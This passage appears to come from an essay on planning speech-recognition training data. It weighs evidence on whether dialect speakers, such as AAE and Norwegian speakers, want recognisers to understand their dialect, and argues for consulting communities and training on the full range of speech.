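The second half depends on what people would choose if they had a choice. Neither product logs nor habits formed with recognisers that failed them can show that, so the team has to ask. "How do you talk to your phone?" would only tell the team about habits. A better question is "How would you like to talk to your phone if it understood you either way?"

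There is little evidence on whether people want machines to understand their dialect. Solberg and Ortiz think it likely that many Norwegians use their dialect with machines or would prefer to, but they offer no survey, and dialect has a much more secure social status in Norway than in Jamaica or Australia. De Timmerman and colleagues cite work in which AAE speakers rated chatbots lower the more AAE features the chatbots produced. They also cite a study of AI writing tools, which African American users found alienating both when the tools failed to recognise AAE and when they tried to imitate it. This evidence is mostly about how a machine should talk back, and people can dislike a machine imitating their dialect but still want it to understand them.

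Observing how people speak to a recogniser could be more informative than asking them about it. A team could give some families a recogniser already trained on their variety and, with their consent, compare their requests in the first week with those some months later. If they still use the standard variety after months of being understood either way, that suggests a real preference. If they come to use dialect features more often, their earlier use of the standard was at least partly a workaround.

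Until someone has asked the community which kinds of speech it wants recognised, training on the whole range is the safer choice. People can still use the standard with such a recogniser, perhaps with a few more errors, whereas training only on standard speech leaves them no other option. If a community clearly says it wants good recognition only of its standard speech, the planners should accept that and record fewer hours of dialect. But they should also ask the people who speak the heaviest forms, who are most affected and could easily be outvoted by a majority of lighter speakers.
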